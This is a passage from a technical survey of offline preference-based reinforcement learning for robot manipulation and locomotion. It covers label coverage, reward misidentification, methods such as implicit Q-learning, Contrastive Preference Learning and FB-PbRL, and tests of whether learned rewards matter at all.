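Comparisons leave some gaps that more recordings of the same kind would not fill. These are easiest to see when the total reward is a weighted sum of features, such as average speed or peak contact force. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the list of feature values for trajectory $\tau$. For this case, Zhan and colleagues describe coverage with a matrix built from the feature differences in the labelled pairs:

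$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(\phi(\tau_n^0)-\phi(\tau_n^1)\right)\left(\phi(\tau_n^0)-\phi(\tau_n^1)\right)^\top$$

If $v$ is the average difference in features between the target policy and the reference trajectories, the coefficient is

$$C_{\text{lin}} = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

This is large when the target and the reference differ in a way that the compared clips hardly did. If the clips never differed in that way, the matrix has no inverse, and the labels do not limit the error.

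Suppose the arm can grip a plate from the side or from above, but people only compared clips that used the same grip. Adding 10 to the reward of every side-grip clip would leave every predicted preference unchanged. The labels therefore can't determine which grip is better, although the policy has to choose one. A neural network will still score both groups, but the gap between their scores depends on arbitrary factors such as the network's starting weights.

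Only pairs that compare one group with the other can fix this. Suppose one feature is 1 for a side grip and 0 for an overhead grip, and one labelled pair in 100 compares the two grips and has equal values for all other features. For a target that differs from the reference only in its grip, $C_{\text{lin}}^2$ is 100. With ten such pairs in 100, it is 10. The other labels provide no information about which grip people prefer.

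Labs can create the same gap by accident. Comparing clips from the same stage of a task is a good way to learn about skill, but if every pair is like this, the labels never show that a plate in the rack is better than one still in the gripper.

Shared features can link groups that nobody compared. If people care only about speed and contact force, labels on side grips also help score overhead grips. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) learn a set of features, typically a few hundred, from unlabelled recordings, then treat each segment's reward as a weighted sum of them. A label on one pair therefore affects the scores of all segments that share those features. This makes good use of scarce labels, but it assumes that the features capture what people care about. The features summarise how the robot moves through its environment, and two grips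 with similar features may still differ in a way that matters to people.

### The missing zero point

Comparisons between trajectories of equal length can't determine the zero point of the reward. Ren and Xie note that this does no harm in their setting, where every trajectory has the same number of steps. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes each policy's total by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

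The constant does matter if an attempt can end early. Suppose one policy finishes in 40 steps with a true total reward of 10, and another takes 100 steps and earns 8. A reward model that adds 0.1 to every step gives them totals of 14 and 18, so the slower policy scores higher. Any constant above about 0.033 reverses the order.

A constant that is too high encourages the robot to keep going, and one that is too low encourages it to stop. If knocking the plate off the table ends the attempt, a robot whose rewards are all negative may have a reason to knock it off. Christiano's team rescaled the learned reward to have zero mean, which sets the constant but doesn't ensure that its value is right.

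Comparing complete attempts of different lengths would provide evidence about the constant. In the example above, the two attempts differ by 60 steps, so adding 0.1 to the reward at each step changes their predicted difference by 6. But with unequal lengths, a reward model can also learn to score length instead of quality. A lab could instead manually set the value of ending an attempt. This requires a little of the reward design that preferences were meant to replace, but choosing one number is easier than designing a whole reward function.

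### Features that always vary together

If every preferred clip shows a large red box and every rejected clip shows a small blue one, the labels can't show whether people care about size or colour. Numerical scores would have the same problem, but comparisons are especially prone to it because each carries at most one bit of information. Researchers call the resulting mistake *causal confusion*. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" when it happens during reward learning.

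Tien, He and colleagues (2022) published the first systematic study of this problem, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. For each of three simulated tasks, they trained reward models on 52,326 scripted comparisons, then trained policies on the learned rewards.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
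|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the bad policies above the good ones, so the policy learners were not at fault. In the reaching task, the bad policy folded its arm and spun very fast. Joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, so spinning raised the learned reward. Removing the joint angles and speeds, which do not affect the true reward, improved the policy drastically.

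The feeding task failed for a different reason. Nearly all the recordings brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, so the spoon's distance from the mouth and its signed difference in position (positive in front of the mouth, negative behind it) decreased together. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed difference instead of a shorter distance, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Removing irrelevant features didn't help here, because the spoon's position is relevant to the task.

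In another feeding experiment, hiding the information about the food cut success from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so the robot needed it to learn what people wanted but not to perform the task.

These policies practised freely in a simulator, so they could reach behaviour far from anything in the labelled pairs. An offline learner that stays near its recordings would probably not discover extreme spinning. This protection is only partial, since the red and blue boxes may both be in the recordings. Keeping a learner near the data is also harder than it sounds. When Tien and colleagues penalised policies for leaving the training data during online training, performance got worse.

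### Asking people for their reasons

The obvious way to find out whether someone cares about size or colour is to ask. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, uses it as follows:

1. A neural network converts each trajectory into a list of numbers, and a language model converts the reason into a list of the same length.
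2. The method splits the trajectory's list into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder.
3. Training adjusts the network so that the first part accounts for the preference. In the stricter of two versions, it also pushes the remainders of the two clips towards equal scores.

If size and colour are separate directions in the list, the credit goes to size because of the stated reason, and colour goes into the remainder.

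In the main test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. When the task was to pick up a cube, the larger one was always red during training and always blue afterwards. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the correct clip after this swap under the stricter version of the method.

| Training | Numerical states | Camera images |
|---|---|---|
| One task, labels only | 54% | 17% |
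| Two tasks, labels only | 60% | 17% |
| Two tasks, labels and reasons | 82% | 71% |

An accuracy of 17% is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the image-based model had mostly learned to favour red. Reasons also seem useful when only some labels have them, since accuracy on numerical states was still 78% with reasons for a quarter of the pairs.

With numerical states, simply adding the reasons as a second prediction target raised accuracy on two tasks to only 62%, so the split matters. The benefit of reasons also varies by task. With four tasks, they raised accuracy on picking from 71% to 77% but lowered it on pulling from 91% to 86%. Giving tasks opposite colour schemes removes some of the colour problem even without reasons, because no single colour then goes with success in every task.

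A program generated all the reasons, which were correct, and every experiment was in simulation. Real people may give a vague reason, or a plausible one that wasn't the basis for their choice. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons can be noisy or costly to collect. For a fixed dataset, somebody also has to ask for the reasons while the labellers are still available.

### What a lab can measure

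A lab can check for some of these gaps directly. It can count how many pairs compare clips from different groups, such as a side grip with an overhead grip, and check whether the clips in any pair differ in length. Once it has chosen a list of features, it can compute $\Sigma$ and look for directions in which the compared clips barely differ. For instance, if size and colour always change together by the same amount, the direction "larger but less red" has a value of exactly zero.

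Each labelled pair adds at most one independent direction to the matrix, so 100 labels can't cover every direction when there are 300 features. This matters only if the target policy differs from the reference in an uncovered direction. Checking that requires a target, but the best policy is unknown because it depends on the true reward. A practical substitute is the average feature values of the best recorded attempts, which show only whether the labels can support a policy that behaves like those attempts.

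The concentrability coefficients are much harder to estimate. In continuous motion, no two recordings pass through the same state, so any estimate depends on how the lab defines similar states. The lab also can't tell from the recordings whether a missing behaviour is rare or never occurs. If none of 500 independent recordings shows a certain placement, the lab can be 95% confident that its frequency is below about 0.6%. For a target policy that always places the plate that way, the ratio is then at least about 167, and it is infinite if the true frequency is zero.

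No calculation can reveal a feature that nobody recorded, or confirm that the true reward is among the candidates. Accuracy on held-out pairs can't show that the model learned the true reward either, as Tien's results show, because those pairs usually contain the same coincidences as the training pairs. A more useful test uses labelled pairs without the coincidence, such as a large blue box against a small red one. If the dataset has a few, the lab can leave them out of training and check which box the reward model prefers. Otherwise, the lab needs new labels, and perhaps new recordings.

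## Learning a policy without leaving the data

Once a lab has gathered its recordings and labels, the method it chooses for training the policy should find the best behaviour that the recordings support, without favouring behaviour that looks good only because nobody recorded or judged it.

Most methods fit a reward model and then run an offline algorithm on its scores. Others train the policy or the value function directly on the comparisons. One method from 2026 first learns how the robot can move and then uses the labels mainly to work out which task people want.

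### Implicit Q-learning on learned rewards

Implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021, produced many of the scores in earlier sections. It never evaluates an action missing from the recordings, so it avoids assigning an inflated value to dropping a plate.

The algorithm learns two functions. $Q(s,a)$ estimates the value of a recorded action, and $V(s)$ estimates the value of a state if the robot takes one of the better recorded actions there. Training pulls $Q(s,a)$ towards $\hat r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$ and fits $V$ by minimising

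$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[w\,\left(Q(s,a)-V(s)\right)^2\right], \qquad w = \begin{cases}\rho & \text{if } Q(s,a) > V(s)\\ 1-\rho & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions. As $\rho$ rises towards 1, $V$ moves towards the value of the best recorded action. If half the recordings lower the plate slowly, with a value of 5, and half lower it quickly, with a value of 3, then $V$ is 4 at $\rho = 0.5$, 4.4 at 0.7 and 4.8 at 0.9. No recording shows the arm letting go at five centimetres, so the network's false value of 7 for that action does not affect $V$.

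The policy then imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$. With $\beta = 3$, slow lowering gets about 400 times the weight of quick lowering. The policy can still produce actions outside the data. If the robot passes to the left of a glass in some recordings and to the right in others, a simple policy network may average the two paths and send the robot into the glass.

This protection does not cover errors in the reward model. Suppose slow and quick lowering are really worth 4 each, and reward errors alone make their values 5 and 3. The errors cancel on average, but at $\rho = 0.9$ the state's value is still 4.8, because the formula gives more weight to whichever action the reward model overrated. The extra 0.8 then enters the target for the step before, where the same thing can happen again. Caution about unrecorded actions doesn't help, since both actions are in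 the recordings.

Liu and colleagues prove a bound that combines the two sources of error. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the recordings and $\hat\pi$ the learned policy. In simplified form,

$$J(\mu) - J(\hat\pi) \le \xi + \frac{1 + C}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\xi$ is the loss due to the offline algorithm itself, and $\epsilon$ is an upper bound on the reward model's average error on the recordings. The concentrability coefficient $C$ is the ratio of the average reward error on the learned policy's behaviour to the average error on the recordings. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $C = 3$, the factor in front of $\epsilon$ is 400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an average reward error of 0.01 could lower the policy's return by 4, out of a maximum of 100.

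A policy that stays close to the recordings tends to have a smaller $C$, but a lab can't calculate $C$ because it depends on the true reward. $C$ can also be very large when positive and negative errors cancel on the recordings but not on the new policy's behaviour.

### Lower values where the models disagree

OPRIDE chooses its questions by comparing several value functions, and it also uses these functions to reduce the influence of doubtful estimates. In each training batch, Yang and colleagues lower the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 at the 30% of steps where the functions disagree most.

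If the next state has an estimated value of 7, its contribution to the target falls from 6.93 to 4.9. A false value shrinks to about a third of its size after passing back through three such steps.

The adjustment is pessimistic only when future values are positive. With a next-state value of −7, the contribution would rise from −6.93 to −4.9, and the doubtful action would look better. Yang's analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which rules this out. But comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward, so a lab using this method has to make sure its learned rewards are positive.

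A test on seven Meta-World tasks separates the effect of the discount from that of OPRIDE's choice of questions. With randomly chosen pairs, the average score was about 46 with the ordinary discount and 58 with the adjusted one. The score for picking objects from a bin rose most, from 32 to 72, while the score for inserting a peg fell slightly. Subtracting a penalty from uncertain rewards gave an average of only 47.

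The settings need careful tuning. With the values above, the full method scored 93 on bin picking. The score fell to between 71 and 73 when Yang and colleagues adjusted 10% or 50% of the steps instead of 30%, and to similar levels when they set the smaller discount to 0.5 or 0.95. They describe performance as robust to the smaller discount, which fits some of their tasks better than this one. A lab that tunes such settings by running each policy on the robot is no longer working fully offline.

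Adversarial Preference-based Policy Optimization (APPO), which Kang and Oh published in 2025, is pessimistic about the reward function as a whole. It builds on the idea behind FREEHAND, which chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the labels. Searching that set exactly is impractical with neural networks, so APPO replaces it with a penalty. In outline, it solves

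$$\max_\pi \min_r \left\{ J(\pi; r) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\text{ref}}[r(\tau)] + \lambda D(r, \hat r) \right\}$$

where $D$ measures how far a candidate reward function $r$ departs from the fitted one on the recorded comparisons.

APPO trains two learners against each other. One improves the policy, and the other searches for a reward function under which that policy does badly. If the labels don't cover dropped plates, the second learner can give drops a very low reward at almost no penalty, so a policy that drops plates scores poorly. It can't give gentle placement a low reward if people have often preferred it, because the penalty would be large. APPO's guarantee on the number of samples it needs assumes good coverage of whole trajectories, which is a demanding condition.

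### Returns that some recording achieved

The anticlockwise orbit showed how useful joining pieces of different recordings can be. In *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out that joining also creates more opportunities for reward errors to do harm.

Their example can be restated with a robot carrying plates. In one recording, the robot starts at the table, carries the plate slowly and places it, for a total reward of 3.5. In a second, it starts at the table, carries the plate fast and drops it. In a third, it starts at a shelf, carries the plate fast and places it. An algorithm can join the second and third recordings into a route that starts at the table, carries the plate fast and places it. If the true rewards are 1 for the fast carry and 2 for the placement after it, this route is worth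 3, less than the slow one. But if the reward model overestimates that placement at 3, the joined route appears to be worth 4, and the algorithm chooses it.

A *Decision Transformer* would take the slow route here. This type of policy learns to predict the next action from recent states and actions and from the *return-to-go*, the total reward from that point to the end of the recording. Given a high target return at the table, it imitates the recording from the table that achieved one. However, it is poor at combining recordings, so it would struggle to produce the orbit.

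Tu's method, DTR, combines the two approaches. It trains a Decision Transformer policy with the loss

$$\mathcal L_\pi = \mathcal L_{\text{DT}} - \lambda_t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i Q(s_i, \hat a_i)\right]$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{DT}}$ penalises differences from the recorded actions and states, and $\hat a_i$ is the action that the policy proposes. The weight $\lambda_t$ starts at zero and grows steadily during training. The policy therefore first learns to reproduce high-return recordings and only later moves towards actions with higher estimated values.

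A deployed robot receives no rewards, so it can't update the return-to-go in the usual way. DTR instead lowers the target by a fixed amount at each step. It starts from five targets, ranging from half to twice the best return in the dataset, and at each step it takes whichever of the five proposed actions has the highest estimated value. No recording reaches the targets above the best return, and DTR relies on the value estimate alone to judge the actions proposed for them.

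DTR also trains several reward models and rescales each model's output before averaging the results. The raw outputs differed little between states, which gives the policy learner a weak signal. Rescaling the average enlarged those differences but also the errors, which grew less when each model's output was rescaled first.

Tu and colleagues trained on the 2,000 crowd-labelled pairs per task that Yuan's team released. The table gives average scores on nine simulated locomotion datasets.

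| Policy learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer alone | 67.5 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 73.3 |
| An earlier transformer with a value function | 78.3 |
| DTR | 82.9 |

The combination does better than either part alone, but an existing method of the same general type already achieves about half of DTR's lead over implicit Q-learning. Nearly half of that lead also comes from a single dataset, on which the hopping robot's score rose from 50.8 to 90.7. DTR averaged 79.6 without the growing weight and 80.3 without the rescaling. On six tasks with a simulated hand, DTR averaged 49.1, against 38.1 for implicit Q-learning, though it did worse on one of the two pen-turning datasets.

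These 2024 results are now mainly a historical baseline. Tu's theoretical guarantee is also for an algorithm like FREEHAND rather than DTR itself, which doesn't search for the least favourable reward function. The team leaves combining DTR with such a search to future work.

### Labels for simulated attempts

A reward model trained on few labels could make fewer mistakes if it had more of them. LEASE, the method by Liu and colleagues, generates the extra labels by program:

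1. Learn a model of the environment from the recordings, and fit three reward models to the human labels.
2. Let the current policy act in the learned environment, and pair up the resulting attempts.
3. Label each pair with the clip that the reward models prefer, and discard the doubtful labels.
4. Retrain the reward models on the human and generated labels, continue training the policy, and repeat.

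The program keeps a generated label only if the models' average probability for the preferred clip is high and the spread between their predictions is small. With thresholds of 0.85 for the average and 0.05 for the standard deviation, predictions of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.97 meet both conditions. Predictions of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.70 have a high enough average, 0.89, but their standard deviation is about 0.12, so the program discards the label.

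The method resembles Sim-OPRL, except that no person judges the simulated attempts. Like choosing questions by disagreement, it misses mistakes that all the reward models share. Liu's error bound for the reward model reflects this. One term shrinks as the number of labelled pairs grows, but another equals the share of wrong generated labels times the largest possible loss on one pair. With 5% wrong labels and a maximum loss of 4, that term is 0.2 however many pairs the program generates. Stricter thresholds lower the share of wrong labels but leave a narrower set of clips to learn from.

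Liu's team used the first 100 of Yuan's 2,000 pairs for each task, with crowd labels for locomotion and scripted labels for the simulated hand. They report performance comparable to a baseline that used all 2,000. This suggests that the filter removes enough bad labels to be useful on these tasks. The simulated states are lists of joint angles and speeds, though, and a model of a real kitchen would be much harder to learn.

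### Inverse Preference Learning

Hejna and Sadigh's Inverse Preference Learning, from 2023, removes the separate reward network. It relies on the fact that a value function already implies a reward:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right]$$

If an action has a value of 5 and leads to a state worth 4.5, the implied reward is $5 - 0.99 \times 4.5 \approx 0.55$. The method substitutes the implied reward for $\hat r$ in the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts $Q$ until the implied rewards fit the labels. Many value functions fit the same comparisons equally well, so the method also adds a penalty that keeps the implied rewards small.

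One network now replaces two, so errors can't build up between separate training stages. But $Q$ still implies a reward function, which can favour the wrong feature. The method stays near the data in the same way as the offline algorithm that supplies $V$. With implicit Q-learning, $V$ depends only on recorded actions.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

Contrastive Preference Learning (Hejna et al., 2024) trains the policy without a value function. It assumes that people compare the quality of the robot's decisions, not the reward it collected. The quality of a decision is its *advantage* $A^*(s,a)$, which is how much better or worse it is to take action $a$ in state $s$ than to follow an ideal policy from that state.

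The loss follows in three steps. First, replace reward with advantage in the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{e^{\sum_{\sigma^+} A^*(s,a)}}{e^{\sum_{\sigma^+} A^*(s,a)} + e^{\sum_{\sigma^-} A^*(s,a)}}$$

Second, suppose that the ideal policy also earns a small bonus, of size $\alpha$, for keeping its choices varied. A standard result then links its action probabilities to the advantage:

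$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \quad\text{so}\quad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

Third, substitute this into the first formula and train the policy $\pi$ to make the observed labels likely. Leaving out discounting, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal L(\pi) = -\log \frac{e^{\alpha\sum_{\sigma^+} \log\pi(a\mid s)}}{e^{\alpha\sum_{\sigma^+} \log\pi(a\mid s)} + e^{\alpha\sum_{\sigma^-} \log\pi(a\mid s)}}$$

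The method trains the policy with ordinary supervised learning, making the actions in preferred clips more likely relative to those in rejected clips. It can't overestimate the value of an untried action because it never estimates values.

The loss depends only on how likely the policy makes the preferred clip's actions relative to the rejected clip's. Suppose the policy gives the preferred and the rejected action a probability of 40% each, which leaves 20% for all other actions. Lowering the two probabilities to 20% and 10% reduces the loss, because the preferred action is now twice as likely as the rejected one. But actions that neither clip shows now have 70% of the probability.

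Hejna's group reduces this risk by starting training from a policy that imitates the recordings and by giving the sum for the rejected clip a weight below 1. With a weight of 0.5, the change in the example would not affect the loss, so training would not push the policy towards it. The method uses unlabelled recordings only for imitation, so the robot can't learn from a labelled clip of a good placement which earlier movements lead there, as it could with a value function.

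### Fine-tuning vision-language-action models

A similar loss can adapt a *vision-language-action model*, a large robot policy that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. The lab stores a set of the model's own attempts, ranks them and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. It usually borrows the loss from Direct Preference Optimization, a method for language models, which replaces $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ above with

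$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before fine-tuning. The loss then rewards changes relative to the original model, which encourages the new one to stay close to it. This protection is weak, since the loss can still fall when both attempts become less likely.

GRAPE, a method from late 2024, applies a loss of this kind to whole attempts by OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters. It ranks the attempts by task success, the model's own confidence and constraints that a vision-language model proposes, such as keeping the gripper away from obstacles. Success rates rose in simulation and on a physical arm. GRAPE repeats the cycle with fresh attempts, which makes it a repeated-batch method. Its rankings come mostly from programs rather than people.

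In practice, a failed attempt often runs until time is up, so its sum includes many more steps than that of a quick success, and the difference in length can dominate the comparison. Many newer models also generate movements by gradually refining random noise, which gives no simple formula for the probability of an action, so the lab has to approximate it.

The 2026 peeling experiment is useful real-robot evidence that stored human judgements can improve a policy that already works. But the policy was trained only for peeling and learned from the judgements through a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show that a direct preference loss would improve a general-purpose model as much.

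### A target among recorded attempts

Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, introduced Offline Preference-guided Policy Optimization (OPPO), which treats a preference as a statement about similarity. An encoder network turns each recorded trajectory into a list of numbers $z$, and a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ learns to reproduce the trajectory from that list. The labels then guide the search for a target $z^*$ that lies closer to preferred trajectories than to rejected ones:

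$$\min_{z^*}\; \max\left(\lVert z^* - z^+\rVert - \lVert z^* - z^-\rVert + m,\; 0\right)$$

With a margin $m$ of 1, a target at distance 2 from the preferred trajectory and 2.5 from the rejected one has a loss of 0.5. The loss reaches zero once the target is closer to the preferred trajectory than to the rejected one by at least 1. Training also adjusts the encoder, so that trajectories people like end up near one another.

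The policy stays near the data because it learns only to imitate. The target $z^*$ is less constrained and may not correspond to any recorded trajectory. This helped on nine locomotion datasets, where the policy averaged 79.7 with the learned target and 64.7 with the encoding of the best recorded trajectory. But nothing ensures that the policy behaves sensibly when the target is far from all the encodings it trained on.

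Those scores relied on a generous number of labels from a scripted teacher. When Kang's team reduced the labels for the hopping robot from 50,000 to 1,000 and 500, the average score over three datasets fell from 94 to about 84. They call this robust, but on the most varied dataset the score fell from 89 to 60 with 1,000 labels.

On simulated lifting and can-moving tasks with human labels, OPPO averaged 89, compared with 75 for a transformer reward model combined with implicit Q-learning. Nearly two-thirds of that gap came from the can-moving task with demonstrators of mixed skill, where many recordings were worth avoiding. These results are from 2023, with three training runs each.

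### Finding the task in a general representation

FB-PbRL, which Yang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses the labels at a later stage. It first trains for a long time on unlabelled recordings to learn where the robot's actions lead. It then uses the labels to learn which of those outcomes people prefer.

The first stage estimates how often the robot will pass through each future state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. Storing this for every pair of states would be impossible, so the method approximates it as a product of two learned lists of numbers:

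$$M(s, a, s') \approx F(s, a, z)^\top B(s')$$

The *backward* features $B(s')$ describe a state, and the *forward* features $F(s,a,z)$ describe where an action leads under a policy for task $z$. The value of an action is the sum, over future states, of the expected visits times the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of backward features, $r(s) = B(s)^\top z$, and the features don't overlap, this simplifies to

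$$Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

A list $z$ of a few hundred numbers therefore specifies a task, and the policy for that task comes almost for free.

The second stage searches for $z$. Let $b^+$ and $b^-$ be the average backward features of the preferred and the rejected clip. The loss is

$$\mathcal L(z) = -\log \frac{e^{z^\top b^+}}{e^{z^\top b^+} + e^{z^\top b^-}}$$

With two features, a gentle clip might average $(0.8, 0.1)$ and a clattering one $(0.2, 0.6)$. If $z = (1, 0)$, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, and the predicted chance of preferring the gentle clip is 65%. Training then moves $z$ in the direction $(0.6, -0.5)$, towards the feature the gentle clip had more of. While the features stay fixed, every local minimum of the training loss is also a global minimum.

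The expression $B(s)^\top z$ is a very simple reward model whose features come from unlabelled data, although the paper says that its method needs no reward model. The method does avoid training a large network on a few labels.

The full version then fine-tunes $z$, the features and the policy together, because features learned for every possible task are not ideal for any one of them.

The main tests used recordings of an agent that explored for novelty without a task, with five million steps for each simulated robot. A scripted teacher labelled 2,000 pairs of 200-step clips for each task. Each row below shows the average score across four tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000.

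| Robot | Best rival | FB-PbRL, search only | FB-PbRL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point in a maze | 338 | 69 | 571 |

(The original gives 345 for the cheetah with search only, but the four task scores average 424.)

Fine-tuning is essential in the maze and helps everywhere else. But on one maze task, even the full method scored only 6. The goal is in the bottom-right room, but the recordings start in the top-left and very few reach the far corner.

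Reducing the labels from 2,000 pairs to 200 lowered the quadruped's score by only about 10%. This fits the design, because most of what the policy needs comes from the unlabelled recordings. In another test, FB-PbRL used 2,000 preferences over 10,000 recorded steps, while an ordinary forward-backward model received the true reward for 10,000 steps. FB-PbRL scored higher on the quadruped (826 against 562) and slightly lower on the walker (699 against 720). Preferences are not more informative than true rewards, so FB-PbRL probably did better on the quadruped because only it fine-tuned its features for the task.

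To test the search for $z$, the team fine-tuned the same features with a conventional reward model. This scored 537 on the cheetah, 601 on the walker and 714 on the quadruped, well below the full method on all three. Giving the preferences too little weight in training also worsened performance on the quadruped.

Results with human labels are less clear. With 200 human-labelled pairs on a button-pressing task, FB-PbRL succeeded 71% of the time and LiRE 70%. On a task where a simulated hand turns a pen, with 100 human-labelled pairs of 100-step clips, FB-PbRL scored 70 when trained on recordings of people and 89 when trained on recordings of a policy that imitates them. DPPO, a 2023 method that also trains the policy directly on preferences, scored 76 and 75 respectively.

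The pen labels contradicted the benchmark's true reward in 60% and 55% of pairs, so the good scores can hardly come from the labels' agreement with that reward. The basic method also performed poorly on the pen, and the team had to add imitation of the recorded actions. This was probably necessary because FB-PbRL otherwise has little to stop its policy from choosing unrecorded actions. That matters less when the data come from an exploring agent that has tried a wide range of actions, but demonstrations of pen-turning cover only a narrow range.

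Pre-training took about 20 hours per robot and fine-tuning about 10 hours. A lab can reuse the pre-training for other tasks on the same robot, so the pre-training time per task falls as the number of tasks grows.

### What the families assume, and how they score

Each family of methods interprets the same label differently. Suppose that in one clip the plate starts just above its slot and the arm lowers it clumsily, while in another the arm skilfully carries a plate from across the room but hasn't reached the rack when the clip ends. A person who values progress prefers the first clip, and that label suits a reward model, since the states near the slot deserve a high reward. Contrastive Preference Learning would treat the same label as evidence that the clumsy lowering was better behaviour. If the person prefers the second clip for its skill, the reward model may learn to assign high reward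 to being far from the rack. OPPO assumes that the preferred clip is closer to an ideal attempt, and FB-PbRL assumes that a simple combination of its features captures what people want.

Few tests give several families the same labels. In the OPRIDE work, Yang and colleagues compare five methods on ten Meta-World tasks, apparently with ten questions each. The task scores average as follows:

| Method | How it uses the labels | Average |
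|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | Reward model, then implicit Q-learning | 31 |
| Inverse Preference Learning | Value function fitted to labels | 56 |
| Contrastive Preference Learning | Policy fitted to labels | 57 |
| LiRE | Reward model from ranked clips | 61 |
| OPRIDE | Reward model, chosen questions, adjusted discount | 67 |

The direct methods did much better than the plain reward model, which is plausible because a transformer can easily learn the wrong reward from ten labels. But two methods with reward models did better still, so using a reward model is not necessarily a disadvantage. All the methods had the same number of labels, but OPRIDE chose its own questions, so the labels themselves differed.

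FB-PbRL's tests suggest a different order. Over 16 control tasks, the full method averages about 701, Shin's disagreement method 375, OPPO 273, LiRE 257 and DPPO 192. Shin's method scored far lower than FB-PbRL even though it could choose its questions. OPPO and DPPO rely on imitating good recordings, and an exploring agent produces few of them. LiRE did well on Meta-World but poorly here, so its rank depends heavily on the tasks, the recordings and perhaps how carefully each team set up the other methods.

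In all these comparisons, the team running the test had developed the method with the best overall average. The type of recordings a lab has is a better guide to choosing a method than the rankings. Skilled but narrow demonstrations favour methods that imitate, while broad exploratory recordings favour methods that learn what actions lead to. If the good pieces are spread across separate attempts, the lab needs a value function to join them, which in turn requires some protection against overestimated rewards.

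## When the labels make no difference to the result

A policy trained on preferences can score well even if it learned nothing from them, because it can also learn from the recordings. The rankings in the previous section are all based on policy scores, so they don't separate the two effects. To do that, researchers replace the rewards with useless ones and measure how much the score drops.

### The constant-reward test

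Shin and colleagues did this with 17 D4RL datasets before choosing any for their experiments. They replaced the true reward at every step with either zero or the dataset's average reward, then trained policies with advantage-weighted regression as usual. Neither replacement contains any information about which steps were good. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | True reward | Constant | Zero | Random behaviour | Degradation |
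|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 | 0% |
| Running robot, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
| Running robot, random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 | 20.0% |
| Merging traffic | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 | 57.7% |
| Maze2D-medium | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 | 86.3% |

The last column measures how much a policy loses without useful rewards. If $G$ is the score with true rewards, $A$ and $Z$ are the scores with average and zero rewards, and $U$ is the score of random behaviour, the degradation is

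$$\frac{\max\left(G - \max(A, Z, U),\; 0\right)}{G - \min(A, Z, U)}$$

For Maze2D-medium, the degradation is $(134.6 - 44.8)/(134.6 - 30.5) \approx 86\%$. Shin's group kept only the datasets where it reached about 20%, so that a learned reward would have room to show an improvement. Five of the 17 datasets met this threshold, though the random data for the running robot only barely did. On ten of the 17, the degradation was below 5%.

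The medium data for the running robot show that a high score doesn't necessarily mean the reward was learned well. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the true reward 100, reward models trained on comparisons scored between 94 and 103, but a constant reward scored 97 and a zero reward 95.

The result also depends on the algorithm. When the group repeated the test with conservative Q-learning, true rewards gave 2,484 on hopper-medium-replay, a constant gave 1,970 and zero gave 564. Advantage-weighted regression had reached only 1,046 with true rewards, so its score had little room to fall when they were removed. With BEAR, another offline algorithm, the policy for Maze2D-medium scored 19 with true rewards, which is worse than random behaviour, so the degradation was zero. A lab therefore needs to run the test with the algorithm it intends to use.

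### When learning turns into copying

Part of the explanation is simple. Advantage-weighted regression imitates each recorded action with a weight of

$$e^{(R - V)/\beta}$$

where $R$ is the total reward that followed the action, $V$ is the average for that state and $\beta$ sets how sharply the weights differ. If all rewards are zero, $R$ and $V$ are both zero and every action has a weight of 1. The algorithm then does exactly what *behavioural cloning* does, which is to imitate all the recordings equally. The same holds for implicit Q-learning, the usual choice in preference research, because zero rewards make its $Q$ and $V$ zero as well. If the recordings come from an expert, copying them produces an expert policy whatever the labels say.

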